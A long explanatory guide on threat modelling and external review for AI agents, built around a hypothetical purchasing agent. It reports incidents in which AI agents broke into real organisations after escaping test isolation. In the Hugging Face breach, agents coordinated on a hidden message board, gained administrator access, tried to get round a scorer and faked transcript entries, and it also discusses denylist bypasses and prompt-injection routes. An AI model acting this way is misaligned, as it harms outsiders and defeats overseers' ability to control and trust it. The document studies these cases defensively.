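On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Average precision was 0.81, meaning about four in five reported threats were correct. Average recall was 0.36, meaning the teams missed almost two thirds of the threats they should have found. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

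Teams varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60, and teams that spent more hours did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed. A team therefore can't judge how complete its threat model is by how finished the work feels.

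Professionals might do better than these students, although the students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had two hours at most, according to a source the study quotes. A bigger reservation is that the experts counted overlooked threats against STRIDE's own checklists, so a threat that wasn't on a checklist did not count as overlooked. An agent that splits a purchase into ten permitted orders fits none of STRIDE's categories, so 0.36 probably overstates how well teams would do on systems like the purchasing agent.

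STRIDE still helped. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Before, they assumed that some kind of login existed. After, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts.

Later research is consistent with this. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes Scandariato and colleagues' values as similar to those from later experiments. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two approaches in an industrial case study. "Risk-first" analysts decide which harms matter most and then look for threats that could cause them, while "risk-last" analysts collect threats and rank them afterwards. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats and described attacks in more detail. The risk-last group found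 more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. One case study can't establish that risk-first analysis would find twice as many high-priority threats elsewhere, but starting with the losses that would harm it most takes the purchasing team very little effort.

### What the published defences leave out

A team that copies its safeguards from published research also inherits the gaps in that research. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories and found five gaps between the categories. One is the case where an agent takes an action that it has permission to take but was not asked to take. The other four concern how researchers test defences and what they assume.

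Many developers give an agent a denylist, a list of commands it may not run. In one surveyed paper, a language model searched for ways around 1,709 real denylists from GitHub, and 69.0% to 98.6% of them failed, depending on the type of bypass. The surveyed papers that propose sandboxes or access controls tested their defences on attacks the researchers had made up themselves, and none tested its defence against those bypasses. When a paper reports that a defence stopped every attack, the purchasing team should find out who chose the attacks.

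Another gap is that two groups of researchers don't cite each other, though both study the mistake of relying on a check that may no longer hold. One group looks at agents that check a file or web page and act after it has changed. The other looks at tools with hostile instructions in their descriptions, which the agent's software approves once and trusts from then on. A company that has learned to check a price again before paying may not think to recheck a tool's description.

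Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes "an honest policy author". Rashidi is mainly concerned with mistakes, such as an overly broad permission set in a hurry, though an administrator could also write rules for his own profit. If the administrator types 50,000 instead of 5,000, an enforcement point that works correctly will still apply the wrong limit. Rashidi considers this more consequential than the gaps about testing. To find such errors, the team can ask what would happen if each rule were wrong, and then submit an order that the rule is supposed to stop.

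The remaining gap is that researchers test isolation and access control separately. Isolation confines an agent to a restricted environment, for example by letting the sub-agent connect only to the mail server. Access control decides which actions it may take there. If each stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But if they fail against the same attacks, 10% do, and the second defence adds nothing. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two on the same attacks, so a buyer can't tell whether the real figure is closer to 1% or 10%.

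The survey's search was not exhaustive, and eight of its categories contain only one paper each. Rashidi infers the gaps from missing citations and missing comparisons, so a paper outside the sample could already fill one of them. The list of papers and their categories is public, so the survey is fairly easy to check.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Threat models tend to miss abuse that combines several actions, each of which is allowed on its own. For example, a purchasing agent with a limit of 5,000 euros per order can spend 49,000 euros by placing ten orders of 4,900 euros each. The usual method overlooks the total because it examines one part or one arrow of the system diagram at a time. Examining every combination would take far too long, since an agent with 32 tools has 496 possible pairs of tools and 4,960 groups of three.

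*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids this by starting with outcomes. The company lists the outcomes it can't accept and works out the smallest set of actions that would produce each one. The enforcement point records which types of action have occurred during a session (one continuous piece of work) and refuses any action that would complete one of these sets. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents or send email outside the company, but not both in the same session.

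Banning pairs of actions can miss abuse that takes three or more steps. An agent could read a document, copy its contents into a new file and send that file to a colleague who shouldn't see it, even though each pair of steps is acceptable. The design therefore also bans longer sequences. For a simulated office with 32 tools, Muruaga sorted the tools into eight types of action and needed to ban seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

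When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the scope of the first with the scope of the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Here *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the banned combinations. The intersection (∩) contains only what is in both sets, as the attenuation rule requires. The union (∪) contains everything in either set, so a sub-agent inherits every ban on the agent above it.

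To test the design, Muruaga assumed that an attacker controlled the model, and inserted the harmful action directly. In four simulated settings, including an office and a bank, attempts to send data or money to an attacker succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence and never with it. In another test set, the defence blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one banned pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

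With this protection, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks when a simulated person could approve doubtful actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. The design also does little when a single permitted action causes the harm, since 60.4% of such attacks still worked. Muruaga tested a simulated version of a rival defence, which tracks how sensitive the data is, on the same cases, and 59.2% of the attacks worked. This is close to the comparison Rashidi asks for, but it doesn't show whether the two defences missed the same attacks, so a company still can't tell whether it would gain by using both.

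This approach depends on a complete list of bans. Muruaga proposes measuring completeness as the share of unacceptable outcomes that at least one ban covers, and the office scored a perfect 1.0. But an outcome that nobody listed doesn't lower the score. Scandariato and colleagues' recall figure has the same limitation, because it counts only the threats on STRIDE's checklists.

### How to stop the ten orders

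Banning a pair of actions is the wrong control for the ten orders, because they are one action repeated. A ban on two orders in a session would also stop the clerk from buying paper and then toner. Muruaga's design handles this better with a budget that shrinks with each action, and sub-agents inherit only what remains. In one test, the system allowed two money transfers under the budget and refused the third.

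However, the system starts afresh with each session. When Muruaga split a banned combination across two sessions, it went through, and the paper lists this as a known limitation. Ten orders in ten sessions would go through as well. The purchasing company's running total of orders therefore has to outlast the session. An order of amount *a* may proceed without the manager only if

*a* + *T* ≤ 5,000

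where *T* is the total of earlier orders that the company counts together with this one. With no earlier orders, the first order of 4,900 euros passes. The second brings the total to 9,800 and goes to the manager. The difficult part is deciding what to include in *T*:

| What *T* adds up | What it still misses |
|---|---|
| This clerk's orders since Monday | One order on Sunday evening and another on Monday morning |
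| This clerk's orders in the last seven days | Several clerks who buy from the same supplier |
| All orders from this supplier in the last seven days | A purchase divided among several suppliers |
| All the agent's orders in the last seven days | One order of 4,900 euros every week, or 254,800 euros a year |

The last row catches the most, but ordinary business could easily exceed 5,000 euros a week, and the manager would then get more requests than he can read properly. A company might use the third row together with a yearly limit for each supplier, based on what it normally spends.

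The enforcement point also has to check and update the total in one step, or two orders that arrive together could both pass. Muruaga's proof that banned combinations can't occur similarly assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

### Facts that add up to a secret

The information revealed across several requests is harder to add up than the money spent. Suppose the clerk may ask the agent for the total pay of any group of four or more people, but not for one person's salary. She asks about a department of five and learns that their pay totals 200,000 euros a year. She then asks about four of them and gets 158,000. The rules allow both questions, but by subtracting one answer from the other she learns that the fifth person earns 42,000 euros.

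Surapani and colleagues compare this problem to old attacks on statistical databases, in which attackers used a series of harmless queries to obtain protected facts. Database designers responded by auditing queries and adding small random errors to the answers. These methods don't transfer directly to an agent, which draws on many sources and combines them by reasoning in ordinary language. It might work out that an office is about to close from a removal firm's quotation, a calendar entry and a cancelled order for chairs.

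The open problem, which the review calls "aggregation bounds", is how to limit the total an agent may learn or infer to what its task requires. No mechanism in the review does this. A banned pair could stop the agent from emailing its conclusion to a supplier, but the clerk could still read it on her screen. A ban on reading the sources together would often make the agent useless, since people want agents because they combine information. For now, Surapani and colleagues expect companies to detect such violations only by auditing the logs afterwards.

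For both money and information, the team can identify results it would refuse if someone requested them in one step, then check whether the agent could reach them in several. A tester can then place ten orders of 4,900 euros from separate sessions in a copy of the system. The second order should go to the manager for approval, but two small orders for paper and toner should still go through without it.

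### Boundaries that nobody tested

An analyst who uses STRIDE writes down assumptions at the start and later discards every threat they rule out. One team in Scandariato and colleagues' study assumed that the system had unlimited storage, so the team had fewer denial-of-service threats to consider. This saves work if the assumption is true, but if it's false, the threats are missing from the list and the diagram doesn't show that they are. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, point out that in practice analysts leave such assumptions implicit, which makes them even harder to question.

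Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) shows what can follow from a false assumption about a boundary. Anthropic was working with an outside firm, Irregular, to test its models on exercises that required them to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the models did have access, and neither firm knew.

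In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
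| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false assumption weakened several safeguards at once. Anthropic had run the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for the public versions, a step it considers safe only in a contained environment. The assumption also made the models less cautious, because a model that assumes it can't reach the internet has reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Someone writing a threat model could easily count the closed network, the decision about filters and the model's training as three separate layers of defence, but here all three depended on the same unchecked assumption.

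Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that reading, although it was also discussing an independent review with METR. The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

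A trust boundary can also take effect too late. One of the flaws that Rashidi verified in the US government's vulnerability database affected older versions of Claude Code. The program asked users whether they trusted a project before it started work, but it could run some of the project's code before they answered. Anthropic has fixed this. A diagram would have correctly shown a trust boundary controlled by the user, but not that code could run before the user decided.

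Threat modellers can find such cases by asking who last tried to cross the line and what happened. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before the evaluations as one measure that could have prevented the incidents. The purchasing company's testing has a similar weakness. It runs many of its tests in a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, and if one setting in the copy still points to the real service, the system will pay a real supplier for a planted order of 6,000 euros.

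Before any other test, a tester should therefore try to reach the real payment service from the copy, using a harmless request such as a balance enquiry. The attempt must fail, and the same request from the live system must succeed, or the failure may only mean that the service was down. The tester should repeat both requests after any network change and ask any outside firm that runs part of the copy to show its own result.

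### Outsiders who are harmed and not told

The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into waited a long time to hear about it. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. At least one incident had therefore gone unnoticed for twelve weeks or more. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic does not mention contacting whoever ran the other 14 systems on which the malicious package was installed.

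Threat models usually start from a list of the company's own assets, so they tend to overlook these people. An outside party appears on a data flow diagram only if the system is supposed to exchange data with it, and Anthropic's test environment was supposed to have no connection to anyone. McDermott and Fox's definition of an abuse case does include harm to any stakeholder, but a team listing its stakeholders will naturally think of customers, staff and suppliers. The team will look for ways a stranger could use the agent to hurt the company, but may never consider the harm the agent itself could do to people outside it.

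Ranking abuse cases by the damage to the company makes the omission worse. Suppose the purchasing agent copies one supplier's confidential price into a note to a competing supplier, which then offers slightly less and wins the contract. The first supplier never learns why it lost, and the company has saved money. The case will come near the bottom of the ranking, and nobody will have much reason to look for it.

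The question to ask is who outside the company could suffer, and how they would find out. The team can record the answers in a few extra fields of the abuse case:

| Field | The agent reveals a supplier's price to a competitor |
|---|---|
| Outsider harmed | The supplier that quoted the price |
| Could it find out alone? | No. Only the company's log contains the note |
| How the company would notice | Each night, a program searches outgoing notes for confidential prices |
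| Who tells the supplier | The finance director, who does not depend on the purchasing department's results |
| Deadline | Two working days after the discovery, even if the company is still investigating |
| What the notice contains | The price, the recipient and the date |

A nightly search for exact prices would miss a note that said "your competitor is about ten per cent cheaper", so a person should also read a sample. The search still matters more than the deadline for telling outsiders. In Anthropic's case, nearly all of an outsider's wait was the time the company took to notice the problem, and a strict rule about prompt notices would have saved three days at most.

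When the outsider is the first to notice a problem, as sometimes happens, it needs to know whom to contact, and the company has to be able to find out what its agent did. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. A supplier that complained to one of the others might be told that nobody knew who was responsible. The purchasing company can help by putting a staffed contact address and a log reference in every message its agent sends.

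Who an agent might harm depends on what it can reach, so the team can list these people by going through the agent's exit points and network connections and asking who is at the other end of each. If a tester has confirmed that the sub-agent can connect only to the mail server and the purchasing agent, it can directly reach very few outsiders. If the sub-agent has open internet access, or if nobody has checked, the team can't write the list and should restrict the connection before trying.

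## How does outside review find the gaps?

When a purchasing team looks for its own blind spots, it works from the same diagram and assumptions that produced them. External review brings in people who neither built the system nor report to those who did. It takes five main forms, which differ in what the reviewers can see:

| Form of review | What the reviewers see | What they might find in the purchasing system | What they tend to miss |
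|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the design | Diagrams, policies and written assumptions | One person can change the account register alone | A boundary that exists only on paper |
| Adversarial testing | How the running system responds to attacks | A supplier's email gets the agent to pay a new account | Faults that leave the system's replies looking normal |
| Evaluation with inside access | Logs, settings and sometimes the model itself | The agent splits large orders and leaves this out of its reports | Parts that belong to other companies |
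| Public contest or bug bounty (a standing reward for reported flaws) | A product anyone can get, under published rules | A web page takes over the clerk's computer through the agent | Whatever the rules exclude |
| Investigation after an incident | Records of something that really happened | The log recorded a warning that nobody followed up | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

Reading the design is usually the cheapest form of review, and it can start before the system exists. It is good for spotting missing controls, such as a second approver for the register. But the plans for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have shown a network without internet access, because both firms involved mistakenly believed it had none.

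Reviewers are also limited to what their client can access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, points out that developers, deployers and tool providers each have access to different layers of an agent. A reviewer hired by the company buying the agent can read that company's policy, but not the model developer's training records.

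Adversarial testing needs much less cooperation. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) tested two AI systems, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, starting from a basic description of each. Their software wrote 120 attack scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk and tried them on both systems, each running on four models. The stock adviser, which consists of several agents, had a privacy risk score of 65%.

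The 65% score measures how many items on a list of failures the judge ticked, not how many attacks worked. The researchers replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a well-guarded test agent, which pushes the scores up. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. The method is useful for finding faults, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

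Some faults, such as a secret loyalty, may not show in a system's replies, so evaluators need inside access to look for them. With that access, they can also remove a protection to see what it was blocking, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July 2026 when it ran models without their developers' filters.

### What a contest leaves out

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays security researchers for breaking into widely used products by exploiting flaws the makers don't know about. The Berlin contest of May 2026 had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated flaws in all three. Across all categories, the organisers paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws.

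*Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the contest's conditions for entries targeting coding agents. An entry had to exploit a flaw in the agent through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and the attack had to work during a common use of the product. The rules excluded manipulation of the model that crossed no security boundary and flaws that work only in "unsafe or permission-less modes".

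If a web page gets a coding agent to recommend a worse product, the user loses money, but the attack would not qualify because the agent has only written some text. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's passwords while tidying a folder would not qualify either, because there is no attacker. The rule about modes also excludes the many Claude Code sessions that skip permission requests.

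The exclusions make sense for a contest, because judges have to decide on the spot whether an attack worked and the maker needs something specific to repair. Rashidi sees the rules as support for studying the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on. But the rules leave out actions that the agent was permitted to take but nobody asked for, which is one of the gaps Rashidi found in the academic defences. The Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, has kept the same exclusions for its next contest, in Ireland.

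Capacity also limits what a contest can find. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the organisers turned away researchers with working attacks for the first time in the contest's 19 years. A researcher who was turned away may therefore have had a working attack on a product that nobody broke in the contest.

A company that offers a bug bounty can avoid some of these gaps by paying for outcomes. The purchasing company could reward anyone who gets a test copy of its AI to pay an unregistered account, or to spend more than 5,000 euros without the manager's approval. A tester who exceeded the limit through ten small orders would earn as much as one who did it by breaking into the server.

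### Estimating what remains unseen

Contestants sometimes bring a flaw that somebody else has already found, which the organisers call a collision. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists three on the first day. Two were in the coding-agent category, where attacks on Claude Code and Codex worked but used flaws the makers already knew about. It also reports that on the last day, one team's attack on Claude Code used the same flaw as an earlier attempt.

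Overlap of this kind can give an idea of how much is left to find. Suppose two reviewers examine the purchasing system separately. The first finds 24 threats and the second finds 18, of which 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 12 of the second's 18 threats, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the threats too, her 24 are two thirds of 36. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

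where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two reviewers found, and *m* is the number they both found. Together they know of 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 threats, so about 6 remain. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The result depends heavily on how the reviewers worked:

| How they worked | Found by both | Estimated total | Known | Estimated to remain |
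|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, each in their own way | 12 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Separately, but from the same checklist | 16 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| One mostly on email, the other mostly on payments | 4 | 108 | 38 | 70 |

In the second row, the reviewers know of four fewer threats than in the first, yet they seem almost finished because the checklist led them to look in the same places. In the third row, the estimate is far too high because the reviewers divided the work and had little chance to find the same threats.

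The formula also assumes that no threat is much harder to find than the others. Suppose there are 40 threats, and two reviewers each find 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 20 threats, and about 16 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 24. The reviewers have together found nearly that many, so only about one seems to remain. In fact, about 16 remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

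For the estimate to work, the system also has to stay the same between reviews, and someone has to decide when two differently worded findings describe the same threat. If the team in the first row counted 11 matches instead of 12, the estimate would rise from 36 to 39.

Since the 1990s, software engineers have estimated how many defects an inspection of designs or code missed by comparing what different inspectors found. These estimates have generally been too low, and two inspectors have usually been too few for a reliable figure. Threat modelling probably has the same problem, since reviewers who learned from the same catalogues or search with the same AI model will tend to find the same easy threats.

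The collisions on Claude Code at Pwn2Own might suggest that few flaws remain in it, whereas Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three* reports that three researchers broke into Codex with three different techniques. Neither result can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, because the contestants chose their targets for the prize money and all worked under the same exclusions. The purchasing team can use the formula if it gives its two reviewers different starting points and keeps their lists separate until both have finished. The team then has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is high, but it can't safely stop just because the estimate is low.

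### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators all published accounts, so readers can compare what each could see.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. For these tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work in its public products and ran the agents in isolated environments. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows what the tests relied on:

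| What the tests relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents could install software but could not reach the internet | The internal store that supplied the software had flaws, and agents used it as a route to the internet |
| Agents worked separately | They shared a login to the store and used it to leave each other messages |
| Agents could complete the tasks as intended | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents with these tasks looked for other ways to pass |
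| Monitoring would reveal suspicious behaviour | It did, two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue |

The first messages date from May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

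On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board, and they let the test continue. Eight days after the agents took control, their heavy use crashed the store.

OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the store again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws but still relied on the store having no others. Some of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so rebuilding the store could not remove anything the model had learned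 from that board.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands in 41 of the programs that process its users' datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In the process, they used systems belonging to customers of two other companies.

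Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alarm went off in OpenAI's systems. While investigating that alarm, OpenAI found credentials stolen from Hugging Face and realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

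OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. That account fits the events of 27 June better, since the responders already knew which test was causing the problem. But OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, so the people who could have stopped everything may not have known what the responders knew.

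### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. The three reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

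The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others. An agent may also have treated requests from its peers as instructions, although nobody had given those peers authority over it.

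The investigators also explained the motive differently from OpenAI, which said the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data within hours of setting up the board. The agents held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

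The remedy depends on what the agents are trying to do. Moving the answers somewhere safer should help if agents are trying to get them, but it won't help much if they are trying to fool the scorer. In that case, removing the impossible tasks is more promising. OpenAI's own figures support this, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

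The most worrying addition is that agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands or results that an agent had faked. These fakes were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones might have escaped notice. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, but neither report settles whether they do. The purchasing company should therefore keep a log of its agent's actions on a machine the agent can't reach, such as the payment service, and compare it with the agent's own record.

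Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had different evidence about it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is a reasonable inference from the traces on Hugging Face's servers, but the company had no access to the messages in which hundreds of agents planned the attack.

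### What they could not examine

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The period excluded the message boards of May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The questions covered the models, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. They did not cover the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, although it fell within the period. They also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair.

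The investigators could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They estimate they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

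Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no lies but admit they might have missed some.

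It's hard to see how they could have done better in the time, though a second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, and that it suggests experiments that remove parts of that data to learn which ones caused the behaviour.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be right, but so far the only support for it is OpenAI's own account. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

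### What makes a review credible

A review is credible if the reviewers are independent, have enough access, can publish what they find, and can count on a response. The Hugging Face investigation met some of these conditions well and others less well.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. The need for future invitations was a larger threat to their independence. They write in a footnote that they were aware their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and admitting the pressure makes them easier to trust. But any reviewer who depends on the goodwill of the company under review will feel the same pressure, and over the years it can lead to capture,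 where reviewers serve the company they are supposed to examine.

A law could reduce the pressure by requiring companies to admit investigators after an incident above a certain severity. The purchasing company can get some of this benefit if its board chooses the reviewer, agrees the fee in advance and changes reviewers every few years. The head of purchasing should not choose the reviewer, because she controls much of what the reviewer will examine.

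Reviewers should have enough access to test the company's account of itself. The second batch of transcripts greatly improved the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators got it only because OpenAI was willing to provide it. A contract can give reviewers a right to such access. For example, it could let them choose any twenty orders from the log and follow each one from the clerk's request to the payment.

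Confidentiality is the best argument against complete freedom to publish, because a report can reveal trade secrets, personal data or an unfixed flaw. A Trend Micro researcher who helped report the AI flaws from Pwn2Own could discuss them only in general terms until the makers' time to fix them had run out. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. But the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. They stated that it had not, except where they noted otherwise.

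That is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn whether something important is missing. It would be stronger with a time limit, after which the reviewer could publish details of any flaw the company had fixed or ignored.

The duty to respond to findings is easy to forget. At Pwn2Own, the makers of Claude Code and Codex already knew about some of the flaws that still worked on stage. At OpenAI, people received the alarm of 27 June and understood where it came from, but the test went on. The purchasing company should have to answer each finding in writing within, say, thirty days. It can repair the fault, accept the risk and give a reason, or dispute the finding. The reviewer repeats the test after any claimed repair, and the finding goes to the board if the company does nothing.

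Few companies could afford an investigation like the one at OpenAI. A small firm might pay one outsider to spend a few days reading the design and testing the route from the mailbox to the payment service, where a mistake would do it the most harm. It can also ask the agent's seller for existing reviews that state their scope, their date and the version tested. Comparing two sellers will still be difficult because many security problems of agents have no standard adversarial test, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

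### When to review again

A review describes the system as it was on the day. OpenAI's report warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looked important to the person who made it. The purchasing company can't call in outsiders for every new setting, so it needs a list of changes that require another review:

| What has changed | Why the old review may no longer hold | What to review |
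|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | The new model may try routes the old one never found | Repeat the adversarial tests, including those the old model passed |
| The agent gains a tool or a connection to a shared service | The new part may offer a way around an existing boundary | Read the design again, then test every route out |
| The manager's approval limit rises from 5,000 to 20,000 euros | The company now relies more on its other safeguards | Test those safeguards with larger orders |
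| The company repairs the system after an incident | The repair may cover only the fault that somebody noticed | Test the whole boundary before the system restarts |
| An alarm shows the agent doing something nobody intended | An assumption in the threat model is probably false | Pause the agent and have someone outside the team investigate |
| Another company reports a similar incident | The same assumption may be false here | Search the old logs for the same behaviour |

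The last trigger takes little effort to act on and has already proved useful. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins by its models, some of which had happened months earlier. Reviews also need a fixed date, perhaps once a year, to catch small changes that never triggered one.

OpenAI plans to have its own models test its security boundaries regularly, and eventually all the time. These tests could find a new way through a boundary long before the next outside review. But the company that built the boundary also runs the models and employs the people who read the results, so outsiders still need to check some of the tests.

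Someone who isn't waiting for the system to come back should decide whether a change belongs on the list. After the July crash, OpenAI had the rebuilt store running within about a day and resumed its tests the day after that. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store had failed, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the repair worked. A reviewer with no stake in the restart might have asked for a longer search for other ways out.
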